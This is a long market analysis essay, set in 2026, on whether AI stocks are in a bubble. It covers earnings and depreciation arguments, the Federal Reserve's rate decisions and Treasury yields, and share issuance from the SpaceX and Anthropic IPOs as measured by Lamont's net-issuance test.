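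Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the Montreal firm BCA Research, thinks the multiple is only a small part of the problem. In a 28 May summary of his argument, the firm calls AI "primarily an earnings bubble rather than a valuation bubble". *Federal Reserve Policy Risks AI-Fueled Stock Bubble, Wall Street Warns* (Duprey, 2026) says that investors pay an ordinary price for each dollar of profit but assume that profits will keep growing as they have. Such bubbles have tended to form in boom-and-bust industries. Before 2008, for example, bank shares looked cheap because the banks were reporting large profits on loans that later failed.

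Berezin's view implies that the standard warning signs will fail, because a forward ratio of 19.6 would look normal until analysts cut their forecasts. Pramanik argues in *The Earnings Bubble Risk* that an earnings bubble also makes the economic damage worse, because it leaves behind too many data centres and too little reason to build more, on top of shareholders' losses. But BCA did not expect the bubble to burst soon, and its indicators of AI demand gave no sign in May that it was about to.

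Berezin's former colleague Dhaval Joshi refined this idea in August, telling Fortune (2026) that he prefers the term "profit margin bubble". Chip makers can charge very high prices because demand exceeds supply, and Joshi thinks they have little to protect their margins once production catches up. He compares chips with silver, whose price nearly tripled on hopes of demand from data centres, then fell when buyers recognised that other metals also conduct electricity well. If he is right, chip makers' profits could fall even as they sell more chips.

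Optimists agree that the rise in prices depends on profits, but they expect the profits to last. In *Keys to Additional Stock Market Gains in the Second Half*, written for the brokerage LPL on 29 July, Buchbinder (2026) attributes rising share prices mainly to strong earnings growth and expects investment in AI to support that growth further. He also points to healthy profits in several sectors outside technology. Analysts' price targets in late August implied that the S&P 500 would rise 19% over the following year and technology stocks 24%, although such targets are nearly always above the current price.

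Grantham's and Berezin's views are more similar than their labels suggest. A high CAPE with a normal forward ratio means that profits are far above their long-run level, which is what worries Berezin. Their main disagreement is with the optimists, over whether 2026 profits are a new normal or a temporary peak. Grantham also claims that investors pay too much for each dollar of current profit, but the forward ratio supports this less than the CAPE does.

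### Chips that wear out and customers who borrow from their suppliers

AI investment raises reported profits before anyone knows whether it will pay off. Suppose a chip maker spends $20 billion making chips and sells them to a cloud company for $60 billion. The chip maker reports a $40 billion profit immediately. The cloud company depreciates the chips, spreading their cost over the years it expects to use them. If it expects to use them for six years, it deducts $10 billion in the first year. Together, the two companies report $30 billion of extra profit that year, before any customer has paid for an AI service.

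If the cloud company places the same order every year, the extra profit shrinks. By the sixth year the cloud company is deducting $10 billion for each of six batches, or $60 billion in all, and the two companies together are $20 billion a year worse off unless AI services bring in enough to make up for it. This can happen even if spending only stops growing. If orders stop, the chip maker loses its $40 billion at once, while the cloud company's deductions continue for years.

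According to Sharecafe's *BCA Research Warns of Emerging AI Bubble*, Berezin expects Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to own about $2 trillion of AI-related assets by 2030, and thinks that depreciation on those assets could exceed the companies' combined earnings that year. Spread evenly, $2 trillion comes to $400 billion a year over five years, or about $670 billion a year over three. Annual depreciation therefore depends on how long the chips are assumed to last, which the companies decide themselves. If they assume six years and the chips are obsolete after three, their current profits are too high and they will have to report large losses later.

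Another worry is that suppliers are paying for their own sales. Shiller and Black describe CoreWeave, a data-centre company that buys Nvidia's chips and received an investment from Nvidia. They compare such deals with the vendor financing of the dot-com years, when makers of telecoms equipment lent customers the money to buy it. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on chips costing $3 billion to make, the chip maker reports $7 billion of profit. But it has in effect swapped its chips for a stake in the customer, so the profit is real only if that stake turns out to be worth $10 billion.

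It can make sense for a supplier to finance its customers, because it may know better than a bank which ones will succeed. CoreWeave's largest client is also Microsoft, which can pay from its own income. The important question is how much of total demand depends on such deals.

Several kinds of evidence would help settle the dispute. If rental prices for three-year-old chips stay high, the accounting lifetimes are realistic, but if cloud companies begin to write down chips early, Berezin is right about depreciation. AI developers' income from ordinary customers should eventually cover the cost of the computing they buy, without new money from suppliers or shareholders. The test of Joshi's version is whether Nvidia and Micron can hold their margins once supply is no longer short. A large fall in share prices while profits held up would support Grantham's view.

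By August 2026, reported profits and margins were both at record highs, and the reported figures mostly supported the optimists. But Berezin's theory of an earnings bubble also predicts record profits before the fall, so they are not evidence against it. Data on how long chips last and on margins after the shortage could count against the theory, but will take years to arrive.

### Share prices from June to December

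The S&P 500 stood at about 7,500 at the end of June and was 0.8% lower a month later. Bysshe (2026) reports in *The Most Bullish Valuation in 30 Years. So Why Aren’t Investors Buying?* that chip stocks weakened during July, while energy, industrial, transport and healthcare shares took the lead. Because investors moved their money into other sectors, the fall in technology stocks did not pull down the whole market.

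By 31 July, companies that had beaten analysts' earnings forecasts had gained an average of only 0.1% in the days around their announcements, compared with the usual 1.0%. Investors seem to have already expected good results, or to have doubted that they would last.

Lichtenberg reports that Microsoft rose 18% and Amazon 10% in the last week of July, while Alphabet fell 4% and Meta nearly 10%, though all four had reported strong earnings. He takes this as a sign that investors no longer reward AI spending unless they can see what it will earn. That is plausible, and it fits the sharp falls in Oracle and the chip maker Broadcom after disappointing forecasts in December 2025, which Shiller and Black saw as a tentative sign of discipline. But one week is weak evidence, and Alphabet had published its results the week before, so its 4% fall was not an immediate reaction to them.

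This discipline does not fit well with Dalio's description of buyers who no longer check prices, since at least some investors were checking them company by company in the summer of 2026. But investors who compare companies with each other can still overpay for all of them, and the dot-com boom also had losers before its peak.

The market recovered in August, and July's fall in chip stocks did not turn into a crash. Cambridge Associates' *Last Week at a Glance* (2026) reports that US shares rose 3.7% in the first week, after a weak jobs report made a rise in interest rates less likely, which put them up 13.8% for the year. The following week, Cambridge Associates reported, chip and data-storage companies were again doing better than the market because of demand for AI hardware. On 16 August, at the end of that week, Fortune published Joshi's remark that the chip boom was "unwinding". The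 S&P 500 gained 2.62% over the month, and technology was among the three leading sectors, according to the broker EXANTE (2026).

The S&P 500 rose from about 7,440 on 30 July, when the podcast came out, to 7,731 in late August, and it set a record in October. Anyone who sold when the podcast came out had missed a gain of at least about 4% by the time of that record.

Anthropic, which was newly listed, was the most volatile large AI stock that autumn. It listed on 19 November at $83 a share and closed its first day up 17% (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Within a week the shares had fallen below the offer price (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, at roughly $120, according to Fortune. Nobody's estimate of Anthropic's long-term profits can have changed that much in two weeks. Swings of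 this size are normal for a new share with few past profits to go by, but Anthropic's share price now also affects Amazon's reported earnings, and through them the valuation of the whole index.

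## Interest rates in mid-2026

The day before the podcast came out on 30 July 2026, the Federal Reserve left its policy rate at 3.5% to 3.75% for the fifth meeting in a row after a quarter-point cut in December 2025, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady, but 3 officials vote for hike* (2026). Treasury yields, which investors set by trading government bonds, were rising, but the Fed had not yet started raising its own rate. By comparison, it raised its rate by 2.5 percentage points in the run-up to the 1929 crash and by 1.75 points in 1999 and 2000.

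### The July meeting

The Fed's rate-setting committee voted 9 to 3 to leave its interest rate unchanged. The three dissenters wanted a quarter-point rise. They were Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, who run the Federal Reserve Banks of Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) note in *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight* that this was the first time since 2016 that three members had dissented in the same direction.

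The dissenters were worried about inflation, which had been above the Fed's 2% target for more than five years. The war with Iran had made it worse. After the US and Israel attacked on 28 February, Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of global oil and gas supplies. In the week before the July meeting, oil briefly cost more than $100 a barrel. The Associated Press's *Fed leaves interest rate unchanged but with 3 dissents* (2026) also lists tariffs and AI data centre construction as causes of inflation, because the construction raises the price of chips, equipment and electricity.

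Kevin Warsh, the committee's new chair, told reporters that members had also asked whether higher prices for memory and logic chips were a sign of broader inflation or just a conspicuous exception. The AI boom may therefore be helping to cause the rate rises that Dalio thinks could end it, though oil probably mattered more that summer.

Warsh's main point was that market rates had risen without action by the Fed. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), he says that yields on Treasury debt of all maturities had risen "materially" since the June meeting, both before and after adjusting for inflation. Some of the increases were in the largest tenth of those between meetings over the past twenty years. He welcomed the rise. He has stopped hinting at future decisions because he wants investors to react to economic news instead of to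 the Fed. Rosenberg and Rainey understood him to suggest that higher bond yields were restraining inflation for the time being. Higher yields can do this to some extent, because mortgage and corporate bond rates depend more on Treasury yields than on the policy rate.

As Warsh spoke, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose by about a tenth of a percentage point to 5.2% and briefly reached its highest level since 2007, while short-term yields fell. A 30-year bond pays fixed amounts of money, so its buyers want a higher yield if they think the Fed will be slow to act against inflation. The S&P 500 lost 1.5% that day but recovered the loss the next day. Neil Dutta of the research firm Renaissance Macro blamed Warsh for failing to show that he was serious about inflation.

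The June meeting had the opposite effect. Fed officials had previously expected to cut the rate once in 2026, but in June they projected one increase instead, according to the Miami Herald. The 2-year yield jumped by 0.16 percentage points, while the 30-year yield slipped slightly, according to Newsquawk's *TREASURY WRAP*. A tougher Fed can thus lower long-term yields, which matter most for shares whose profits lie far in the future, so a higher policy rate is not always bad for owners of AI stocks.

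### Why long-term yields rose without the Fed

The table shows the policy rate and the yields on three kinds of Treasury debt.

| Date in 2026 | Policy rate | 2-year | 10-year | 30-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | 3.5% to 3.75% | 3.47% | 4.19% | 4.86% |
| 17 June | 3.5% to 3.75% | 4.22% | 4.50% | 4.93% |
| 31 July | 3.5% to 3.75% | about 4.27% | 4.73% | above 5.2% |
| 2 December | 3.75% to 4% | 4.86% | 5.07% | 5.42% |

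The January figures come from *2Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026), *10Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026) and YCharts' *30 Year Treasury Rate* (2026), and the December ones from the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The 2-year and 10-year yields were at their lowest of the first half of the year on 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran.

A 10-year yield is roughly the average policy rate investors expect over the next ten years, plus a term premium, the extra return they want for committing their money for that long. If they expect the policy rate to average 3.6% and want a premium of 0.8 points, the yield is 4.4%. If bad inflation news then leads them to expect an average of 3.9%, the yield rises to 4.7% before the Fed has done anything.

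The term premium can also rise if investors become less sure about future inflation, or if the government needs to sell more bonds than they want to hold at the current yield. Warsh has called for the Fed to own less long-term Treasury debt, according to Trading Economics' *US 10Y Yield Steadies on Hawkish Fed Signals* (2026), and other investors would have to hold the debt the Fed gave up.

Until mid-June, yields seem to have risen mainly because investors changed what they expected of the Fed. The 2-year yield, which mostly reflects the expected policy rate, had risen by 0.75 percentage points since January, and the 30-year yield by only 0.07. In July, the 10-year yield rose by 0.3 points, which CME Group's *10 year treasury note futures slip as yields touch ytd high* (2026) attributes to a late rise in oil prices after the Fed decided not to act. A 22 July entry in *Bond Market Update*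 (2026) also cites oil, along with the fear of lasting inflation. In the last week of July, long-term yields rose faster than short-term ones, so the term premium had probably begun to rise as well.

### Dalio's debt argument

In the June interview with Bloomberg, Dalio gave a different explanation, arguing that the US government borrows too much for investors to keep lending to it at low rates. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying, "We're past the point of no return." The government spends about $7 trillion a year and takes in about $5 trillion, so it must sell about $2 trillion of additional debt every year. At a yield of 5%, each year's borrowing adds $100 billion to the annual interest bill, which the government also borrows to pay.

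Dalio points out that "one man's debts are another man's assets". Bondholders who don't expect a good return after inflation will sell or stop buying, and yields have to rise until somebody wants the bonds. This shrinks the extra return that shares offer over bonds, which makes shares less attractive. In this account, the interest-rate trigger does not depend on the Fed.

As evidence, he said that long-term rates were rising relative to short-term ones. That was true in 2025, when the 2-year yield fell by about 18% of its starting level and the 10-year yield by 9%, but not in 2026. The gap between the 10-year and 2-year yields narrowed from 0.72 percentage points in January to 0.42 at the start of June, two days before he spoke. It widened a little in July but was down to 0.21 points by 2 December.

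Government debt also explains the timing poorly. The deficit was already very large in February, when yields were falling, and it did not jump in July. Oil prices and the changing outlook for the policy rate fit the dates much better.

The argument better explains why long-term yields are so high to begin with. In the first half of 2007, the Fed's policy rate was 5.25%. In July 2026 it was more than one and a half points lower, yet 30-year yields were back at 2007 levels. Investors were demanding a lot of extra yield to hold long-term debt, and the amount being sold is an obvious possible reason.

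On 2 December, 10-year inflation-protected Treasury bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, yielded 2.91% on top of inflation, while ordinary 10-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.07%. The two would do equally well if inflation averaged about 2.2%, so investors apparently expected the Fed to get inflation most of the way back to its target. They also wanted a return of almost 3% a year above inflation, which agrees with Dalio's claim that lenders are holding out for a high real return.

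But real yields also rise when the economy is strong and companies compete for savings to invest. In October Warsh said that output had probably grown at an annual rate of more than 3% in the third quarter, and business investment at about a double-digit rate. The cause matters to shareholders because faster growth raises expected profits as well as yields, whereas a glut of government debt raises only yields. I know of no simple way to separate the two causes, and both may be raising yields.

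### From September to December

The Fed raised its policy rate by a quarter of a point on 16 September, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. The vote was 12 to 0, and the rise was the first in three years, as Rogers (2026) reports in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*. In the Fed's transcript of the September press conference, Warsh puts inflation at around 3.6% in the year to August, or 3.2% without food and energy. He had said in August that the Fed must be confident that underlying inflation was falling towards 2% clearly and fast enough, and the committee decided that it was not. The median official expected a policy rate of 4.1% at the end of the year, which implied one more quarter-point rise, and no change in 2027.

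On 28 October the committee left the rate unchanged. The vote was 10 to 2, with Hammack and Fed board member Lisa Cook favouring another rise, according to *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026). Warsh said that credit had tightened for some businesses and households since September, and that investors were getting "somewhat more discerning". He still refused to call financial conditions tight, according to the Federal Reserve's October transcript.

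Yields kept rising, with interruptions. The 10-year yield dipped to 4.64% in late August and was at 4.84% in early November. It moved back above 5% on 1 December, according to Once's *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (2026). Three days later, the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add 92,000. Treasury yields fell by 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points that day, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国国债收益率延续跌势，各期限债券日内下跌6至9个基点* (2026), which would leave the 10-year yield at about 5%.

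The Fed's next decision was due on 9 December. Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reports that at the start of the month, traders considered a quarter-point rise certain. Analysts still expected one after the weak jobs report, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

### Borrowing by AI companies

Higher yields can also hurt AI companies directly when they borrow to build data centres, and in October Dalio said the debt behind AI investment was one of the things that could end the bubble. On the day the Fed raised its rate in September, Warsh said credit was flowing strongly, particularly to businesses, according to the Federal Reserve's transcript.

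The extra interest would be modest for the largest cloud companies. The 10-year Treasury yield rose by 0.88 points between January and early December. If these companies together sold $300 billion of bonds and paid 0.88 points more on all of them, their interest would rise by about $2.6 billion a year. By comparison, Berezin's estimate implies that their depreciation in 2030 would be at least $400 billion if chips last five years. Bonds also usually pay a fixed rate, so higher yields don't affect existing debt until a company refinances it.

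Short-lived equipment is generally less sensitive to interest rates. A company that buys $100 billion of chips and expects them to last five years has to earn back $20 billion a year before it makes any profit. If it borrows the whole sum, a one-point rise in its interest rate adds at most $1 billion a year. How long the chips last and how much customers will pay for them matter far more. This supports Greg Jensen's view that higher rates will slow AI investment less than usual. Warsh's figures also fit that view, since high-tech investment was still leading the growth in business spending in October, six weeks after the rate rise, though that is a short time for projects that companies plan years ahead.

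Data-centre builders with large debts and little income of their own are more exposed than Microsoft or Amazon to a rise in rates, and more likely to be refused loans altogether. Suppose one spends $10 billion on a data centre, borrows $8 billion of it, and earns $900 million a year after running costs. At an interest rate of 8%, it pays $640 million a year in interest and keeps $260 million. At 9%, it pays $720 million and keeps $180 million, almost a third less. If its tenants also negotiate lower rents, it may be unable to pay its lenders.

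### How much pressure higher rates had created

In Dalio's account, interest rates can hurt share prices in two ways, and by early December one had advanced much further than the other. The first is that bonds become a better alternative to shares. The 10-year yield had risen by almost one percentage point since January, and a one-point rise cuts the price of the example share by a third. In June, the CAPE implied an earnings yield of about 2.5%. By December, US government bonds yielded 2.91% after inflation, without the risk of owning shares.

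Measured this way, the equity risk premium had fallen below zero, as it probably had by the end of the dot-com boom. The comparison is harsh on shares, since the forward earnings yield was twice as high in August. But Treasury yields had clearly removed much of the 2026 market's advantage over the market of 2000.

The S&P 500 nevertheless set a record in October, after the Fed's first rate increase. That high is consistent with two explanations. Optimists can point out that expected profits had grown enough to offset higher yields, while Dalio could answer that buyers who no longer consider prices will ignore bond yields too.

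The second way is through owners who have borrowed and can no longer afford the interest. Rates on such loans tend to follow the policy rate, which had risen by only a quarter of a percentage point, so somebody who owes $50 on a $100 share pays about 13 cents more a year. That is too little to force many people to sell, so the trigger Dalio described on the podcast had hardly changed.

It could still do so. The Dow peaked 19 months after the Fed's first rate rise in 1928, and the Nasdaq peaked about eight months after the first one in 1999. In early December 2026, less than three months had passed since the Fed's first rise in September. Traders expected at least three more rises by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026). Three more quarter-point rises would bring the total increase to one percentage point, the same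 as when the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000.

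## Share sales by AI companies in 2026

Dalio's other trigger, a growing supply of new shares, had advanced much further by early December 2026 than the cost of borrowing had. US companies bought back more shares than they sold in most years since 2005, but in 2026 they became net sellers. The size of the change depends mainly on how one counts SpaceX. That choice alone can move the total for the year to mid-November from under $300 billion to $2.4 trillion.

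### IPOs and later share sales

Companies raised $307.7 billion on US exchanges in the first half of 2026, up from $137.4 billion a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). Only the first half of 2021 brought in more. The total includes follow-on offerings, which are share sales by companies that are already listed, and convertible bonds, which lenders can exchange for shares.

| First half of 2026 | Deals | Raised | Largest AI-related sales |
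|---|---|---|---|
| IPOs of operating companies | 74 | $129.9 billion | SpaceX $86.2 billion, Cerebras $6.4 billion |
| IPOs of SPACs (shell companies) | 118 | $23.4 billion | |
| Follow-on offerings | 354 | $112.4 billion | Alphabet $20.7 billion |
| Convertible bonds | 39 | $41.9 billion | Alphabet $19.3 billion, Oracle $5.0 billion, Super Micro $3.8 billion |

The five companies in the last column raised about $141 billion, or 46% of the total. Cerebras makes AI chips and Super Micro makes servers.

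Other firms report different totals. ICR's *1H 2026 Equity Capital Markets Review* lists 69 IPOs that raised about $132 billion. Renaissance Capital's *1Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* and *2Q 2026 US IPO Market Review* together list 82 IPOs that raised $114.7 billion. Their dollar total is lower partly because they count SpaceX at $75 billion, the amount before its banks sold extra shares.

After June the IPO market depended on a few huge sales. July's eight IPOs raised $29.3 billion, including $26.5 billion for the South Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix, according to Renaissance Capital's *July IPO Market Update* (2026). Only nine companies went public in October, seven of them in biopharma, according to Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market*. By the time Anthropic listed on 19 November, the year's 106 IPOs on Nasdaq and the NYSE had raised about $222.6 billion,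 based on figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq's 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026). SpaceX and Anthropic raised at least 70% of that.

In dollars, that is more than three times what IPOs raised in 2000, but it is about the same share of the market. UBS's *Record equity issuance shouldn't be a headwind for equity markets* put the value of all US shares at around $72 trillion in June, so the year's IPOs came to about 0.3% of it. At the peak in March 2000, internet stocks were worth about $1.2 trillion, or roughly 6% of the market, which implies a total of around $20 trillion. The $64.8 billion that IPOs raised in 2000 was also about 0.3% of the market, although far more companies went public that year.

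An AI bubble might produce a handful of giant listings, rather than the hundreds of small ones that the dot-com bubble produced, so the small number of companies selling shares does not rule one out. In Goldman Sachs' July podcast *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), Jay Ritter says the US has averaged little more than 100 IPOs a year since the internet bubble, compared with over 300 in the 1980s and 1990s. Private investors now finance companies for much longer. It is also hard to be a small technology company, above all in AI, where developing a large model costs billions of dollars.

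Operating companies that went public in the first half of 2026 gained an average of 18.9% on their first day of trading, much closer to normal than the 71% average in 1999. Technology companies gained an average of 44.5%, but one of them, Swarmer, rose more than 520% and must have pulled up the average.

### Private funding rounds

These totals exclude private funding rounds, in which a company sells shares directly to a few investors. Dalio's example of the paper billionaire describes such a round. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. The new investors bought about 7% of the company, at a price that valued everyone else's shares at $900 billion.

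Private funding rounds use up investors' cash but don't add to the supply of publicly traded shares. Existing owners mostly cannot turn their paper wealth into money until the company lists and their lock-ups end. A listing therefore matters to Dalio's argument mainly because owners may later sell many more shares than the company sells on the first day.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, counts as an AI stock because it merged with xAI, Musk's AI developer. SpaceX also said in its prospectus that it would spend much of its IPO proceeds on AI infrastructure, according to Yellow's *SpaceX's $75B IPO Lock-Ups Complicate Insider Exit Narrative*.

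SpaceX listed on 12 June at $135 a share. The base offering of 555.6 million shares raised $75 billion, then the largest IPO ever, and valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. Investors bought about 4.25% of the company, or nearly 5% including the shares sold beyond the base offering. All the shares in the base offering were new, so the money went to SpaceX and not to its existing owners.

SpaceX's shares rose 19% on the first day, to around $161. By mid-July they had fallen 33% from their highest close, CFO Dive reports, and in early August they were below the offer price. Insider selling cannot have caused July's fall directly, because the first fixed date insiders could sell was 21 August. Investors may have sold in anticipation of those sales, or because they doubted the business. Lichtenberg reports that the rating agency S&P expected SpaceX to spend more cash than it earns through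 2029, so it may need to raise more.

Lock-ups normally end all at once, after about 180 days. SpaceX instead released shares in stages:

- 20% of the eligible shares after its second-quarter results, according to Darrow Wealth Management's *SpaceX IPO*
- 7% on each of 21 August, 10 September, 25 September, 10 October and 25 October, according to Kaohoon International's *SpaceX Sets June 12 Nasdaq IPO*
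- an additional release if the price stayed at least 30% above the offer price for long enough

The last condition would release more shares when the price was high, which should dampen a surge. From a base of $135, the condition required a price above $175, which the share price fall in July and August made hard to reach.

Musk cannot sell his SpaceX shares until 12 June 2027. According to Webull's *Elon Musk Can't Sell SpaceX Stock Until June 2027*, nearly 6 billion other shares become eligible for sale before then. If the percentages apply to all 6 billion, each 7% release made about 420 million shares eligible, three quarters as many as the base offering. By the end of October, about 3.3 billion shares had been released, worth around $445 billion at the offer price.

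People interviewed by Fortune (2026) said SpaceX chose this schedule to keep billions of shares from reaching the market at once. One said it "could be catastrophic to the share price if everybody wanted to sell". The staged schedule makes that less likely, but it doesn't reduce the total number of shares that can be sold.

### Anthropic

Anthropic marketed its shares at $70 to $78 and then sold them at $83. The base offering of 980 million shares raised about $81 billion and broke SpaceX's record. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). Only about 2% of the shares sold came from existing shareholders, so here too nearly all the money went to the company.

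AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale. They make chips or rent out computing power, and Anthropic needs a great deal of both, so more than a fifth of the $119.5 billion came from companies that stand to get some of it back as sales. Their decision to buy at $83 is weaker evidence of Anthropic's value than the same decision by a pension fund would be.

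Anthropic has little profit history to justify any share price. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.24 billion, about thirteen times that of a year earlier. Part of the loss may be an accounting charge, because a company that has issued convertible notes may have to report a loss when its value rises.

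The shares first traded at $111.50. They closed on the second day at $88.30, 21% below that price, but had risen to roughly $120 by 4 December.

MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), by the fund manager Michael Kramer, takes the lock-up dates from the prospectus. The public offering covered about 8.4% of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares. Current and former employees, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million more from the first day. After that the releases are:

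| Date | Shares released | Value at $120 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $36 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $36 billion |
| 19 January | 353 million | $42 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | $42 billion |
| After the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | $204 billion |

The four dated releases total $157 billion, well above what the public paid in the IPO. More releases follow each set of results for the rest of the year.

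Kramer expects this supply to push the price down, and it might. But he was writing when the shares cost $88, and they rose by more than a third in the next two weeks. The float was still small then, so the rise is compatible with the theory that a small float lets optimists set the price. The releases in the winter will be a better test. The numbers are an upper limit on sales, because many owners may keep their shares.

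### OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had filed confidentially for an IPO by August 2026. Some analysts expected a valuation above $1 trillion. Lichtenberg reported that the expected listing date had slipped from late 2026 towards 2027. OpenAI had not listed by early December, so there was no offer price, lock-up schedule or figure for the share of the company on sale.

If OpenAI listed at $1 trillion and sold between 4% and 9% of the company, as SpaceX and Anthropic did, it would raise $40 billion to $90 billion. Investors had already bought about that much in each of two sales in 2026, $86.2 billion from SpaceX and $93.5 billion from Anthropic. With the usual lock-ups, shareholders could start selling most of the remaining $900 billion or so of OpenAI shares in the months after the listing, possibly while the lock-up on Musk's SpaceX shares was also ending.

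The delay holds back the supply of shares, which should help the prices of other AI stocks for a while. But it may also mean that demand was weaker than OpenAI had hoped, since companies like to sell when investors are eager. Stenlund (2026), in *Börsnoteringarna har slutat i fiasko*, found that the ten largest US IPOs of the year were on average 20.5% below their offer prices in mid-November, just before Anthropic listed.

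### Buybacks and net issuance

If one company sells $10 billion of shares while another buys back $10 billion, investors as a group hold no more stock than before. Buybacks are large enough that they can offset even a record year for IPOs, but in June the big banks disagreed about whether they would. UBS counted $1.2 trillion of buybacks over the previous twelve months. It expected IPOs of $200 billion to $350 billion and later sales of perhaps more than $400 billion, and concluded that the supply of shares could still shrink slightly. *US Equity Issuance Looks to Surge* (Miller, 2026) reports that JPMorgan instead forecast net issuance of about $200 billion.

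Owen Lamont, who used to teach finance at the University of Chicago and now manages money at the investment firm Acadian, measures net issuance without adding up individual deals. The method is in Lamont, in *Bubble Watch, Part 2*:

net issuance = market value now − (earlier market value × (1 + price return))

Suppose all US shares are worth $100 and prices rise by 10%. Without any new shares, the market would be worth $110, so if it is worth $113, companies have added a net $3 of shares. The calculation accounts for buybacks, IPOs, cash takeovers and shares that companies give to their staff. Lamont then adds up twelve months of these net amounts and divides the total by the value of the market, so that different decades are comparable.

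By this measure, companies bought back a net $397 billion in the year to November 2024 and $69 billion in the year to November 2025. In the year to 12 November 2026 they issued a net $2.4 trillion, or 3.1% of the market, according to Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity*.

Of this, $2.2 trillion is SpaceX. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *'70% chance' we're already in an AI bubble*, explains, Lamont's method counts a newly listed company at its full market value, including shares that are still under lock-up and shares that Musk may never sell. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion. One can also count SpaceX by the money it raised, or by the shares that its owners were free to trade:

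| How to count SpaceX | Net issuance | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | $192 billion | 0.2% |
| Money raised in the IPO | about $280 billion | 0.4% |
| IPO plus shares released by the end of October, at $135 | about $720 billion | 0.9% |
| Full market value | $2.4 trillion | 3.1% |

The third row is probably the fairest measure for Dalio's purposes, because he is concerned with what owners could sell if they needed cash. But it is a rough estimate, and most of those owners may have sold nothing.

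Even the smallest figure is a reversal from net buybacks, and nearly all of the reversal comes from a few AI companies. The Magnificent Seven issued a net $276 billion in shares over the year, after net buybacks of $144 billion in the year to November 2024. Alphabet and Meta went from buying back shares to selling them, and Meta announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion for AI. Since the market excluding SpaceX issued a net $192 billion, the other companies together must still have bought back about $84 billion more than they sold.

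The lower figures also fall within the uncertainty in the data. Lamont had earlier put net buybacks at 0.9% of the market in the year to September 2025, or nearly $600 billion if the market was worth $65 trillion. He now puts them at $69 billion for the year to November 2025. Either the measure can change by about half a trillion dollars in two months or he has revised the data, and in both cases $192 billion is not far from zero by comparison.

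If each dollar of new shares lowers the market's value by $5, as in the single-fund example, $280 billion of new shares would lower it by $1.4 trillion, or just under 2%. A fall of that size would not be noticeable in a year when profits grew by half. Sales of $720 billion would lower the market's value by nearly 5%. Ritter thinks the market can easily absorb the new shares, since US companies have recently paid out about $600 billion a year in dividends and $1 trillion in buybacks, and shareholders have to put that money somewhere. He admits buybacks will be lower in 2026, because some of the companies that used to buy back the most shares are now selling them. Lamont points out that in the 1990s the number of technology shares grew by 3% to 5% a year for several years before prices fell.

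Anthropic listed a week after Lamont's count, at an offer price that valued it at about $1.1 trillion. Including it would raise his measure from 3.1% to around 4.5%. Lamont expected the measure to pass its 2021 peak, and it would then be close to its March 2000 level of 5%. If the measure counted the money Anthropic raised instead of its total value, the increase would be only about 0.15 percentage points.

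### Lamont's four-part test

Lamont uses net issuance as one part of a test for bubbles, which he calls the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse". Acadian Asset Management's *We are Not in an AI Bubble* sets out the questions:

1. Overvaluation: are prices unreasonably high by historical standards and in the opinion of experts?
2. Bubble beliefs: do unusually many people say that prices are too high but will probably rise further?
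3. Issuance: are companies selling unusually large amounts of stock?
4. Inflows: are many new investors coming into the market?

He gives issuance special weight because he regards companies as the "smart money". Executives know their business better than outside investors do, and they tend to sell shares when the price is too high and buy them back when it is low. They also take less risk than short sellers. A speculator who shorts an overpriced share may be ruined if the price doubles before it falls, whereas a company that issues shares too early only misses a better price. During the dot-com boom, short sellers retreated while companies sold more and more shares.

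Lamont thinks share issuance also helps to end bubbles, by giving optimists more shares than they want. He has found no case of extremely high share prices without heavy issuance, except in markets where companies could not freely issue shares. The pattern goes back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, when promoters founded more than 190 new companies in a year, of which only four survived.

In November 2025, Dalio denied that there was an AI bubble because he did not see heavy share sales. Companies had bought back about $1 trillion of shares in a year, before subtracting the new shares they sold. In early 2026 he saw his other three signs of a bubble but still not heavy share sales, and he told Fortune (2026), "Maybe I should say there's not a bubble yet."

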